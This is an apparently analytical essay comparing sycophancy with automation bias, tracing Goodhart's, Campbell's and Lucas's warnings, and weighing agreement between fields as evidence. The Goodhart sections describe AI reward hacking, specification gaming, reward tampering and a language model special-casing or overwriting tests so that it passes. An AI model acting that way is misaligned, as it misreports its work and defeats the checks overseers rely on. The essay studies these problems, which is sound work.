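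The same people may be vulnerable to both sycophancy and automation bias. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreeable replies had a larger effect on participants who already had a favourable attitude towards AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a task where sycophancy was impossible. In that study, 2,784 people checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures were labelled as coming from an AI, but the researchers had prepared them all by hand, and four of the seven that counted towards the results were wrong. Participants who liked AI and automation more were less accurate and accepted more of the wrong figures.

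The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment as its main example of automation bias, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase "randomised experiment" suggests. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI rather than assigning them at random, so something else about people who like AI may explain their errors. The measurements also came from a survey a week earlier, which fewer than half of the participants had taken.

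The researchers did randomly assign half of the participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. As the report says, this group corrected fewer mistakes. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others. People also avoid extra work in ordinary surveys, where respondents learn to give answers that spare them a follow-up question. Reluctance to type in a correction is therefore not clear evidence of trust in machines.

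Whether the first three figures were right or wrong did not change how participants treated the rest. A bonus for accuracy made no difference either.

### When the trusting user is a language model

Language models now use software tools themselves, so they can be in the same position as the radiologist. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) studied models that look for security flaws in program code with help from a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. The study used 916 pairs of functions (small units of a program), each pair made up of a flawed function and its repaired version. The models also received notes from the analyser, some of which the researchers had falsified. A false assurance stated that a missing safety check was present, and a false alarm stated that a check was missing from the repaired version.

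| Notes given to DeepSeek's chat model | Correct verdicts with true notes | Correct verdicts with false notes |
|---|---|---|
| False assurances about flawed functions | 75% | 64% |
| False alarms about repaired functions | 67% | 79% |

False assurances made the model miss real flaws, but false alarms improved its verdicts. When falsely told that a check was missing, the model looked for the check, found it, and correctly concluded that the function was safe. It disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers and false assurances in only 28%. Liu and Gao then repeated the test on seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly reduced flaw detection, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the seven.

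It may simply be harder to confirm that a check is missing than to find one that is present. To test this, the researchers asked DeepSeek's model to verify each note separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so its main failing in the original task was that it hadn't verified the notes.

Liu and Gao describe this as automation bias in a machine. It can't be sycophancy towards the analyser in the ordinary sense, because the analyser has no feelings or opinions. A general habit of agreeing with anything in the prompt doesn't explain it either, because the models would then have accepted false alarms too.

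The medical students accepted false alarms in more than half of their cases, whereas the models responded to alarms by checking again. This is only weak evidence of different mechanisms, because the tasks were very different and the models were given all the code. But it is a reason not to assume that findings about human automation bias apply to AI systems.

A model's deference to a tool may be more closely related to its deference to its user. Shapira and colleagues found that models which readily adopted a user's false suggestions did the same with a textbook's. A direct test would give a model the same false statement, sometimes as the tool's report and sometimes as the user's opinion, and would include both false assurances and false alarms. If the source made no difference, sycophantic agreement and deference to tools could be one phenomenon inside the model. That claim of sameness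 would be better supported than Moore's, but it would not cover the model's human user.

### Which remedies carry over

One remedy for automation bias is to make people decide before they see the system's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* applies this idea to people judging whether defendants are guilty. Someone who has already reached a verdict should be less likely to accept an AI system's wrong assessment. Liu and Gao cite earlier research in which deciding first reduced overreliance.

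The same remedy can backfire with a sycophantic system, because announcing a decision gives the system something to agree with. All of Batista and Griffiths' participants stated a rule before the chatbot gave them another sequence, and this did not protect those who used the ordinary chatbot. No group kept its ideas private, so the experiment can't show whether stating them made things worse. But participants did best when the sequences had nothing to do with the rule they had proposed.

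This suggests a modified remedy in which people decide first but don't tell the machine what they decided. A manager could write down a view of a forecast, then ask the chatbot to assess the forecast without revealing that view. The written judgement helps the manager resist bad advice, and the neutral question leaves the chatbot less to agree with. This won't help if the question reveals the manager's opinion, or if the chatbot flatters anyone who submits work.

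Deciding first also helped language models only a little. When Liu and Gao had a model reach a verdict before seeing the analyser's notes, its accuracy under false assurances rose by only about 5 percentage points. A separate check of every note worked better. On 300 new pairs of functions, it raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's model under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

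The main remedy for sycophancy is to change the model's training. Moore reports that training on examples in which the preferred answer disagrees with the user can greatly reduce sycophancy, which fits what Blank and colleagues found when they swapped the answers in one model's preference data. But changing preference data would not have helped the crew with the faulty autopilot, or the radiologists, since no model had produced the suggestions they were given.

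Removing sycophancy from a chatbot could either reduce or increase its users' automation bias. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that people would trust a less agreeable model less, so they might check its answers more carefully. But Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people rely more heavily on systems that have performed well. If removing sycophancy makes a model right more often, its users may stop checking and miss the errors that remain. Retraining would still prevent some harm by reducing wrong answers, even if people remained just as likely to accept them.

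Drills have a similar limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills", in which an organization tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. The organization might plant errors in a system's output and count how many the staff catch. This would expose a worker who accepts anything the system produces. But it would expose the harm from sycophancy only if the planted errors matched what the worker already believed, because those are the errors a sycophantic system is most likely to make.

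### What Article 14 requires

The choice of term also matters in law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems, which include software for sorting job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also supply each system in a way that enables its overseers to stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, disregard or override its output, and stop the system.

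Article 14 is mainly about how providers design and supply the system, so Moore is not quite right to describe this as a staff-training obligation on organizations that use AI. But Moore's larger complaint is sound, because the article calls for awareness of a human tendency and sets no limit on how readily a system may agree with its user.

Moore objects that regulators have dealt with the human response to sycophancy "rather than the sycophancy itself". This objection makes sense only if sycophancy and automation bias are different, so it also undermines Moore's claim that they are one phenomenon. If they were, a law about automation bias would already cover sycophancy.

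Other duties in the Act may reach sycophancy indirectly. A system's tendency to agree with users, if the provider knows about it, is arguably one of the limitations that overseers need to understand. Another article requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, and a system that changes its assessments to suit its user might fail that requirement. But most conversations in which people ask a chatbot about a quarrel or a business idea are not high-risk uses under the Act, so these duties would not apply.

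Even where Article 14 applies, a warning about automation bias may not help someone whose system is sycophantic. Suppose a recruiter tells an AI system that an applicant seems weak and asks for its assessment, and the system agrees. The recruiter has been told not to rely too much on the system, but doesn't feel that they are, because the judgement was theirs to begin with. A rule aimed at the system's behaviour could instead require the provider to submit each application twice, with opposite opinions from the recruiter, and report how often the assessment changes.

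## Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the Lucas critique: one finding reached separately?

In the mid-1970s, three researchers warned governments about relying on numbers. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about targets for the money supply, the psychologist Donald Campbell about social statistics, and the economist Robert Lucas about forecasting models. Minton's short personal note, *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions*, treats all three as the same insight and calls them a "triple" discovery. This combines the claim that the three statements mean the same thing with the claim that none of the researchers borrowed from another, though either could be true without the other.

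### What each of them wrote

In the early 1970s many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to target the measure that had so far kept the most stable relationship with incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a country had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, proposed a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry, Goodhart calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

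Campbell wanted governments to test their reforms as carefully as scientists test theories, but warned in *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) that relying on social indicators would "tend to make the indicators themselves the goal of social action". *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) contains what is now called Campbell's law, although Campbell wrote of two laws. The first is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that such use also makes the indicator more likely to distort the process it is meant to monitor. In Texarkana, for example, contractors who were paid to raise pupils' test scores taught them the answers to final test questions. The scores stopped showing what the pupils knew, and the lessons got worse.

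In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas criticized how economic models were used to predict the effects of a policy. These models contain numbers, estimated from past data, for how strongly people respond to things like prices and taxes. Forecasters would put a new policy into the model and leave those numbers unchanged. Lucas objected that people's responses depend on what they expect, so a new policy can change the numbers.

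One of Lucas's examples is the supposed trade-off between inflation and output. In a simplified version of the model,

output above its trend = *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

The reason is that a firm whose price rises can't tell at first whether demand for its own product has grown or all prices are rising. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation happens to be 6%, output is 2% above its trend, and a forecaster with many such years of data will find a steady trade-off. But if the government raises inflation to 6% permanently, people will come to expect it, and the gain becomes 0.5 × (6 − 6) = 0.

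Policy can also change *b*, which depends on the share of the variation in a firm's price that comes from its own market. This share corresponds to reliability in the employer's test. If general inflation becomes more erratic, a price rise is weaker evidence about the firm's own market, so the firm responds less to it.

FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits the law's popular wording, about a measure that becomes a target, to a 1997 paper on audits of British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The wording did not come from Goodhart, Campbell or Lucas. Jerome Ravetz had also described, in a 1971 book on science, how people can meet the formal goals of a subtle task while neglecting the task itself, but he did not state this as a law.

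| | Goodhart | Campbell | Lucas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people rely on | A past statistical relationship | A social indicator | A model of past behaviour |
| What upsets it | Using the relationship for control | Using the indicator for decisions | Changing the policy |
| What goes wrong | The relationship breaks down | People corrupt the indicator, and it distorts what it monitors | Forecasts of the policy's effects are wrong |
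| Why | Not stated | People need good figures | People expect the policy and choose differently |

Goodhart's sentence gives no reason for the collapse, so it is easy to read Campbell's law and the Lucas critique into it. Goodhart does so himself in *Goodhart's law*, which describes the law as containing the core of the Lucas critique but being more general, since authorities that have set a target may also overlook manipulation so that they can claim success. This addition is close to Campbell's law.

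In *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, Chan says that Goodhart's law describes the value of a measure, while Campbell's law describes the corruption that a measure causes. But Chan uses Strathern's wording of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's own sentence is about relationships between quantities and doesn't mention measures.

### Cases that separate Campbell from Lucas

One of Campbell's examples comes from Jerome Skolnick's research on police departments that were under pressure to improve their "clearance rate", the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, which raised the clearance rate. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false.

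This resembles the Lucas critique in that the police were responding to a policy, but the problem could outlast any forecasting error. If a city had judged its police this way for thirty years, everyone's behaviour would have settled down, and a model fitted to the records could forecast next year's clearance rate accurately. Lucas would have no objection to that forecast, but burglars would still be getting lighter sentences for false confessions.

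A tax credit for companies that buy equipment fits the Lucas critique but not Campbell's law. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that companies expected them to last. But governments often intend these credits to be temporary, and a company that expects a credit to end next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit typically absent for five years and then available for one would have about 4.5 times the effect the standard method predicts, though the ratio would probably be smaller in a model that allowed for delays in investment. The forecast is wrong because it misjudges what companies expect, but nobody has corrupted an indicator, and the policy works better than predicted.

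The remedies also conflict. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence" by following rules that everyone understands. The contractors in Texarkana taught the answers because they understood the rule. Campbell suggested outside evaluators, several imperfect indicators instead of one, and a ban on using evaluations to judge individual administrators. None of these would help a forecaster predict how companies will react to a tax credit.

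### Had they read one another?

Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell's law came before Goodhart's. According to Minton, Campbell presented his law in May and October 1974, and Goodhart's paper followed in July 1975. The first talk was at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), Manheim accepts this order and describes the two laws as independent. If the 1969 passage about indicators becoming goals counts as a version of the law, Campbell was six years ahead of Goodhart.

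Lucas may have written his paper some time before it was published in 1976, since its reference list contains nothing dated after 1973. The list also includes nothing by Campbell or Goodhart, so Lucas probably took nothing from Campbell's talks or Goodhart's paper. The notes in the 1984 reprint of Goodhart's Sydney paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, cover banking and the demand for money and mention neither Campbell nor Lucas. Missing citations are weak evidence of independence, though, since people can absorb an idea from conversation or forget where they read it.

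All three drew on earlier work. Lucas disclaimed originality and found most of his argument in the work of Milton Friedman, John Muth and Frank Knight, whose book dates from 1921. Campbell drew on 1950s literature about performance measures in offices and production goals in Soviet industry. A Soviet nail factory would make the largest nails when planners set its goal by weight and the smallest when they set it by number. People had therefore observed the problem at least twenty years before anyone called it a law.

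Minton explains the timing by arguing that governments after the Second World War had steered economies, wars and public services by numerical targets long enough to see the targets fail. The original papers fit this. Campbell discussed the American "body count" in Vietnam, which the military introduced as a more cautious estimate of enemy losses and then used to judge its own battalions. Goodhart was writing about monetary targets, and Lucas about economists who thought a government could lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. All three worked from different evidence under governments with similar habits. Minton concedes that such explanations may be impossible to refute, because one can say of any shared discovery that conditions at the time favored it.

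### How surprising is the coincidence?

Famous cases, such as Newton and Leibniz both inventing calculus, show that independent discovery happens but not how often. Clancy reviews attempts to measure it in *How common is independent discovery?* In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, this would eventually happen to about 2.5% of projects. In structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure they work out in a single database, separate teams had independently worked on closely related structures for 2.9% of proteins. For American patents the figure is about 0.02%.

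In a 2020 study, Bikard searched for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets, which suggests that both papers report the same idea. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, or roughly one pair for every 2,700 papers. This rate is hard to interpret because, as Clancy points out, the method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full. If only one paper in a hundred met these conditions, there would be one pair for every 27 eligible papers.

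For an ordinary idea, then, a second discoverer within a year or two would be surprising, and a third much more so. Important ideas are more likely to be rediscovered because more people are looking for them. If the chance that someone else will publish an idea is 2–3% a year, more likely than not nobody will within twenty years. If it is 10% a year, the chance that nobody will in that time is 12%.

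Even these figures make the coincidence look more surprising than it is. People discuss Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas together because their ideas became famous and seemed to coincide, so the three are not a random sample of ideas. The standard for a match is also looser than in structural biology, where two teams count only if they were working on closely related proteins. The three ideas match only under a description such as "numbers behave differently once people act on them", and a vaguer description would also include Ravetz and the critics of Soviet planning.

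Researchers who reach similar warnings without copying one another may be responding to a common problem. During the First World War, scientists on opposite sides received each other's journals late or not at all, and the titles of their papers became less alike each year. If the work of researchers who don't read one another usually becomes less alike, a common problem is a more likely explanation for their similar warnings than chance.

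### How alignment researchers divided the law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. They distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. The regressional variant comes from noise in the proxy, as in the employer's test.

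In extremal Goodhart, pursuing the proxy leads to conditions unlike those in which it tracked the goal. Suppose that *x* kilograms of fertilizer add 10*x* − 0.1*x*² kilograms to a harvest. A farmer who has never used more than 5 kilograms can approximate this well with 10*x*, which at 5 kilograms predicts a gain of 50 kilograms when the actual gain is 47.5. At 100 kilograms of fertilizer, it predicts a gain of 1,000 kilograms, but the actual gain is zero. The farmer's formula fails because it is too simple. In other cases the relationship itself changes. For example, the link between height and wind speed is different above a certain altitude, so even a perfect formula for the air near the ground will fail there.

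In causal Goodhart, the action someone takes to raise the proxy breaks the proxy's link with the goal. A teacher who changes pupils' grades raises the measure without teaching anyone. This can happen even when the person acting is honest and understands the original relationship correctly. An energy company may understand the wind at a site perfectly, but if it builds enough windmills there, they will change the wind.

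In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's models works even if the regulator offers no reward. For example, suppose that a council scores 100 building proposals, and that

council's score = public benefit + gloss.

All the proposals are equally beneficial. Half use a certain supplier's concrete, and half of each kind are glossy. If the council funds the 50 highest scorers, it funds the glossy ones, and 25 of those use the concrete. Now count concrete and gloss as 1 when present and −1 when absent, and let the supplier favour proposals with a high value of

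concrete × gloss.

The supplier makes proposals glossy if they use its concrete and leaves the others plain. Overall, the proposals are no glossier and use no more of the supplier's concrete than before, but all 50 winners now use it.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this model Campbell's law. If the regulator does offer an incentive, they call it a "cobra effect", after a possibly untrue story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones. But the Texarkana contractors were paid based on test scores, so by these definitions one of Campbell's clearest examples is a cobra effect, not Campbell's law. The label "Campbell's law" now has two meanings, which makes it a jingle. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that their categories don't match what the original authors discussed.

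In *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, Krakovna and a co-author tried to connect the variants with problems in AI. They divided the path from a designer's wishes to a working system into steps and asked at which steps the system departs from those wishes.

| Where the gap opens | Problem in AI | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Between the designer's wishes and the best reward function that the chosen kind of model can express | The model is too limited to express the goal | Regressional |
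| Between that best reward function and the one the designer wrote | Specification gaming and harmful side effects | Extremal |
| Between the reward function as written and the program that runs | Tampering with the reward | Causal |

The boat that spun in circles belongs in the second row. Following the track scored better than similar routes, but circling scored even higher and was far from anything the designer had in mind. A robot that breaks a vase because its reward function ignores vases also belongs in that row. An example for the third row is a system that earns reward by delivering diamonds and might alter its reward function so that rocks count too.

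The rows need different remedies. For problems in the second row, researchers have tried making systems take the reward function less literally, especially in unfamiliar situations. For tampering, they have tried to remove the system's incentive to interfere with its reward.

The mapping has gaps, as Krakovna and her co-author acknowledge. A badly chosen kind of model can also produce extremal effects, which blurs the line between the first two rows. Adversarial Goodhart has no row, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the goal and the proxy. This problem comes from the four variants themselves, since three of them describe how a proxy and a goal can diverge (through noise, extreme conditions or interference) and the adversarial variant identifies who makes them diverge.

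### One law or a family?

The tests that separated sycophancy from automation bias also separate these variants. A noisy hiring test misleads an employer even if no applicant cheats, and windmills can alter the wind even if the measurements were accurate. A second hiring test with independent errors would correct the employer's estimate, but it wouldn't stop the contractors from teaching the answers. Keeping the questions secret would stop the contractors but wouldn't help the farmer. In all the variants, a proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal when someone acts on it, but the mechanisms differ.

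Even Goodhart's original observation may combine several variants of the law. Central banks chose the measure of money with the best record, and part of a best record is usually luck. Regression to the mean would then make that measure's record worsen more than the others', even if targeting it had changed nobody's behaviour. To separate this from the effect of targeting, researchers could look for countries where a measure had an equally good record but the central bank never targeted it.

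A family of mechanisms also doesn't support a law that covers "any" regularity. Campbell thought that the census and the cost-of-living index were relatively immune to corruption, and he urged researchers to find out why. When Orlando Wilson reformed the Chicago police and their record-keeping, reported thefts of less than $50 rose sharply, while reported homicides hardly changed. Officers can leave a small theft out of the records more easily than a homicide, so the risk of corruption depends on the indicator as well as on the pressure.

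Wang and Huang, who compared reward hacking with the economics of employment, use Goodhart's and Campbell's names for different dangers from AI. In their Goodhart regime, a system games an evaluation but leaves it intact, while in their Campbell regime it degrades the evaluation itself. They conjecture that a sufficiently capable system will move from the first to the second. For example, a language model that special-cases its answers to pass a test is gaming the test, while one that overwrites the test is degrading it. Adding tests may reduce gaming but helps little if the system can overwrite the new tests too.

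Campbell's own examples don't divide this way. The Texarkana contractors ruined the test as a measure by gaming it, without changing the test itself. Campbell's second law was about damage to the schools and courts that the figures described, not to the evaluation. The closest AI counterpart might be a company that works on whatever raises its benchmark scores and neglects what its users need. That could happen even if its models never tamper with a test.

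## When agreement between fields counts as independent evidence

Researchers who find the same idea in economics, psychology and AI often take the agreement as a reason to believe it, and sometimes it is a strong one. But researchers in the three fields can also agree because they relied on the same source, made the same mistake, or described their findings so vaguely that the findings could hardly conflict.

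### What another report is worth

Suppose that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.2 before three fields investigate it. Each field has a 0.9 probability of reporting that the hypothesis is true if it is, and a 0.3 probability if it is not. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds start at 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. The first report that the hypothesis is true multiplies them by its likelihood ratio, 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3. The effect of the other two reports depends on how they came about.

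| How the second and third reports arise | Final odds | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of the first and of each other | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 0.87 |
| Each has an even chance of copying the first | 0.25 × 3 × 1.46 × 1.46 ≈ 1.60 | 0.62 |
| Both copy the first | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 0.43 |

In the middle row, the probability that a later report agrees with the first is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the hypothesis is true, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.46. It would take seven such reports, counting the original, to support the hypothesis as strongly as three independent ones.

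Multiplying by 3 each time is valid only if the reports are probabilistically independent. This means that one report does not change the probability of another, both given that the hypothesis is true and given that it is false.

### Different methods can share a mistake

Scientists call a result robust when several different methods produce it. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) argues that ontic independence between methods, meaning that they rely on different materials, theories or assumptions, doesn't guarantee probabilistic independence. Many philosophers have assumed that ontic independence is enough to make methods independent.

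It can be hard to tell whether methods are independent even in the first sense. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists reported a new structure inside bacteria, which they called the mesosome. They had seen it with light and electron microscopes and after preserving the bacteria in several ways. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created the structure, and the apparently different methods shared a preparation technique.

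A weakness shared by several lines of evidence doesn't make their conclusion false. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA was the substance that could turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones. Critics pointed out that all six depended on the same purified material, which might have contained up to 5% protein that the chemical tests couldn't detect. The gap was real, but later research supported Avery and his colleagues.

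Stegenga and Menon also invent a case in which two unrelated tests each support a hypothesis but together count against it. Half the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the suspects from La Jolla, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% of the others for each feature. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But hair colour and blood type are related among these suspects. Only 20% of those from La Jolla have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

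Shared assumptions are a more ordinary danger than such reversals, which Stegenga and Menon don't suggest are common. How much a shared assumption matters depends on how doubtful it is. Suppose our three fields rely on the same assumption, and that if it is wrong, all three will support the hypothesis whether or not it is true. A 1% chance that the assumption is wrong lowers the final probability only from 0.87 to 0.83, but a 10% chance lowers it to 0.60.

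If fields might share a mistake, more agreement beyond a certain point makes the hypothesis less likely. With a 10% chance of a shared mistake, the hypothesis has a probability of only 0.51 after ten unanimous reports. Fields that each miss a true hypothesis one time in ten should disagree occasionally, so unanimity among ten of them suggests that they agree for some reason other than the hypothesis being true.

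### Whether the errors are independent

Probabilistic independence is hard to check, because nobody can rerun the history of three fields to see what would have happened if the hypothesis were false. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, offer a more practical standard. They argue that triangulation, the use of several methods to detect the same thing, works to the extent that the methods' errors are independent. Researchers can often investigate this directly, because they know something about how each method goes wrong.

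Two methods can be independent for one claim and not for another. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood, while magnetoencephalography (MEG) responds to the tiny currents that brain cells produce. If both indicate that an area of the brain is active, they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. But concluding that the area handles arithmetic, for example, also requires an assumption about which mental functions belong to which areas. Both methods depend on that assumption, so their agreement doesn't support it.

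Two experiments on automation bias, one on radiologists and one on medical students, may have independent errors in measuring whether people follow wrong advice from software. But if neither compares the software with a human adviser, both rely on the assumption that people follow the advice because it comes from a machine. Their agreement is good evidence that people follow wrong advice, but not that automation is the reason.

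### Ruling out another explanation

The philosopher Jonah Schupbach thinks probabilistic independence is the wrong standard for most scientific cases. Even if a hypothesis is false, something else may be producing the results, and then one positive result makes another more likely. Stegenga and Menon find this argument compelling, but they still hold that probabilistically independent reports add support.

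In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach bases the value of diverse evidence on explanation instead. As Harris (2025) explains the idea in *Robustness Reexamined*, obtaining a result in a new way supports a hypothesis if the hypothesis predicts that the new way will work and a rival explanation not yet ruled out predicts that it won't. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Collisions with molecules could explain this, but so could some living force in the pollen. Watching more pollen would not have distinguished the two explanations. When grains of inorganic material jiggled too, the living-force explanation failed.

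This account explains why AI can add to what economists already knew about incentives. Schoolteachers and contractors who pursue a measured target at the expense of its purpose might do so because they are lazy or dishonest, and finding another dishonest contractor wouldn't rule out that explanation. The evolved circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers is useful evidence because it is so unlike a contractor. It couldn't be lazy or dishonest, so the problem doesn't always come from human vices.

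Harris accepts that Schupbach's account fits some experiments but shows that agreement can be valuable without meeting its conditions. In one of Harris's examples, a detective questions three people, knowing that only one of them saw a murder but not which one. There are five equally likely suspects. The witness tells the truth, and the other two guess at random. If the first person names a certain suspect, the probability that the suspect is guilty rises from 20% to 47%. It rises to 73% if the second person names the same suspect, and to 100% if the third does too. Each answer adds evidence even though the detective already knows that the three can't be agreeing because they all saw the murder.

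Fields with conflicting theories can provide independent evidence for a conclusion if they reach it separately. Economists who assume perfectly rational agents and psychologists who study biased ones can't both be right about people, but if they separately reach the same conclusion, it is more likely to be true than if only one of them had. If each field instead adjusted its assumptions until it reached the accepted conclusion, the second field's agreement adds no evidence, just as a second person's answer adds none when everyone has agreed in advance what to say.

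### Agreement among models

Agreement between fields is often agreement between their models, with no new observations. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023) review the debate in *Robustness analysis* and note that it is still contested whether such agreement is evidence about the world.

*The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) criticizes one of the main arguments that agreement between models counts as independent evidence. If several bathroom scales from different manufacturers all read 300 pounds, the person standing on them probably weighs 300 pounds. The person's weight causes each reading, which explains why the scales agree. Nothing similar connects a theoretical model with the fact it describes. For example, many models of predators and prey imply that a poison harmful to both will leave fewer predators but more prey. All these models assume that prey feed the growth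 of the predator population and predators reduce the prey. Someone who learns that one of the models has this implication should expect the next to have it too, so the results aren't independent. Their agreement may show that the conclusion follows from the shared assumptions, but showing that real animals behave the same way takes a separate argument.

Dethier, in *The Unity of Robustness*, defends the opposite view. People already treat the output of models as evidence, for instance when they use a model of the solar system to date an ancient eclipse. Probability theory has no separate rule for evidence from models. For any two reports,

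combined likelihood ratio = first ratio × second ratio × (*S* if the hypothesis is true ÷ *S* if it is false),

where *S* is the probability that both reports occur, divided by what that probability would be if they were independent. When a second report has an even chance of copying the first, *S* is 1.06 if the hypothesis is true and 2.17 if it is false. The last factor is then about 0.49, which cuts the second report's value from 3 to 1.46. In the La Jolla case the factor is 0.22, low enough to turn two clues for La Jolla into evidence against it.

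The formula concerns correlations between the models' reports, not between their assumptions. Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, for example, contradict each other but make almost the same predictions about many things. Dethier adds that philosophers have made models look bad by comparing the most famous experiments with sets of nearly identical models. Experiments that share a doubtful instrument have the same weakness as models that share a doubtful assumption.

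Dethier is right that models need no special rule, but Harris's objection still matters when estimating the last factor. Wang and Huang's model of reward hacking and the economic model behind it both assume that tasks compete for limited effort. Anyone who knew the economic result could have predicted much of the AI result without looking at an AI system, so Wang and Huang's model adds little evidence about how AI systems behave. A record of correct predictions would help far more. Astronomers trust the solar system model because it has predicted many eclipses, but Wang and Huang's model has no comparable record.

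### Thirteen measurements and three calculations

The best-known example of convincing agreement comes from the physicist Jean Perrin. In the early twentieth century, when some scientists still doubted that molecules existed, Perrin compared thirteen ways of finding Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance), including measurements of how far tiny grains move when suspended in a liquid. The results agreed, and Perrin wrote that this gave the existence of molecules "a probability bordering on certainty".

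Castellani, in *Convergence strategies for theory assessment*, compares this with an episode from the early history of string theory. Physicists around 1970 were trying to describe the particles that feel the strong nuclear force. Three lines of work led them to a world with 26 dimensions:

- In 1971 Claud Lovelace found that a mathematical fault in one calculation could be removed if spacetime had 26 dimensions.
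- Other physicists wanted to eliminate states with negative probabilities, which make no physical sense. They proved that the theory had none if there were no more than 26 dimensions.
- In 1973 a third group worked out the quantum theory of a vibrating string. It was consistent with special relativity only in 26 dimensions.

When Lovelace presented the first result at a seminar, as a joke, everyone laughed. After the second, physicists began to take the idea seriously.

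Castellani emphasizes that in both cases, agreement made scientists more confident, and critics can question whether the methods were really independent. Perrin's measurements depended on theory too. For example, he could calculate the number of molecules from the movement of a grain only by using Einstein's work on the energy of suspended particles. Castellani concludes that the value of such an argument depends on how one interprets the agreement, not simply on whether it came from experiments.

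If there had been no molecules, though, Perrin's thirteen procedures would have had no common quantity to measure and could easily have given thirteen different numbers. The string theorists, by contrast, were working out the consequences of closely related mathematics, and their calculations would have led to 26 regardless of how many dimensions the world has. Their agreement therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence about the world's dimensions. It was much better evidence that the theory itself needed 26 dimensions.

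That result may have been some evidence for the theory. Peter Goddard, one of the physicists involved, felt that such a striking result would have no reason to exist unless the theory had something to do with physics. But string theory failed as an account of the strong force, and physicists later reinterpreted it as a theory of all the forces. When they included the class of particles that contains electrons, the number of dimensions became 10.

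Even Perrin's argument depends on more than the unlikelihood of a coincidence. Castellani cites Richard Dawid's view that scientists also needed reasons to think that no explanation without atoms, including any not yet thought of, would account for the agreement.

### How agreement becomes cheap

The simplest reason agreement may not be independent evidence is that it comes from a common source. Most of the surveyed sycophancy experts attributed sycophancy to training on human preferences, but they have probably read many of the same papers, so their answers are far weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations.

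Reused examples have a similar effect. Different discussions use the boat that spun in circles to illustrate specification gaming, reward hacking and extremal Goodhart. A reader who sees the example under all three terms has still learned about only one event.

A borrowed model brings its conclusion with it if the borrowers keep the assumptions that produce that conclusion, as Wang and Huang largely did.

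Loose definitions are harder to notice, because the reports may be independent. Suppose three fields describe a hypothesis so broadly that each will report it with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. Three independent reports then raise its probability only from 0.20 to 0.26. One hypothesis of this kind is "numbers behave differently once people act on them", a broad description that covers Goodhart's, Campbell's and Lucas's warnings.

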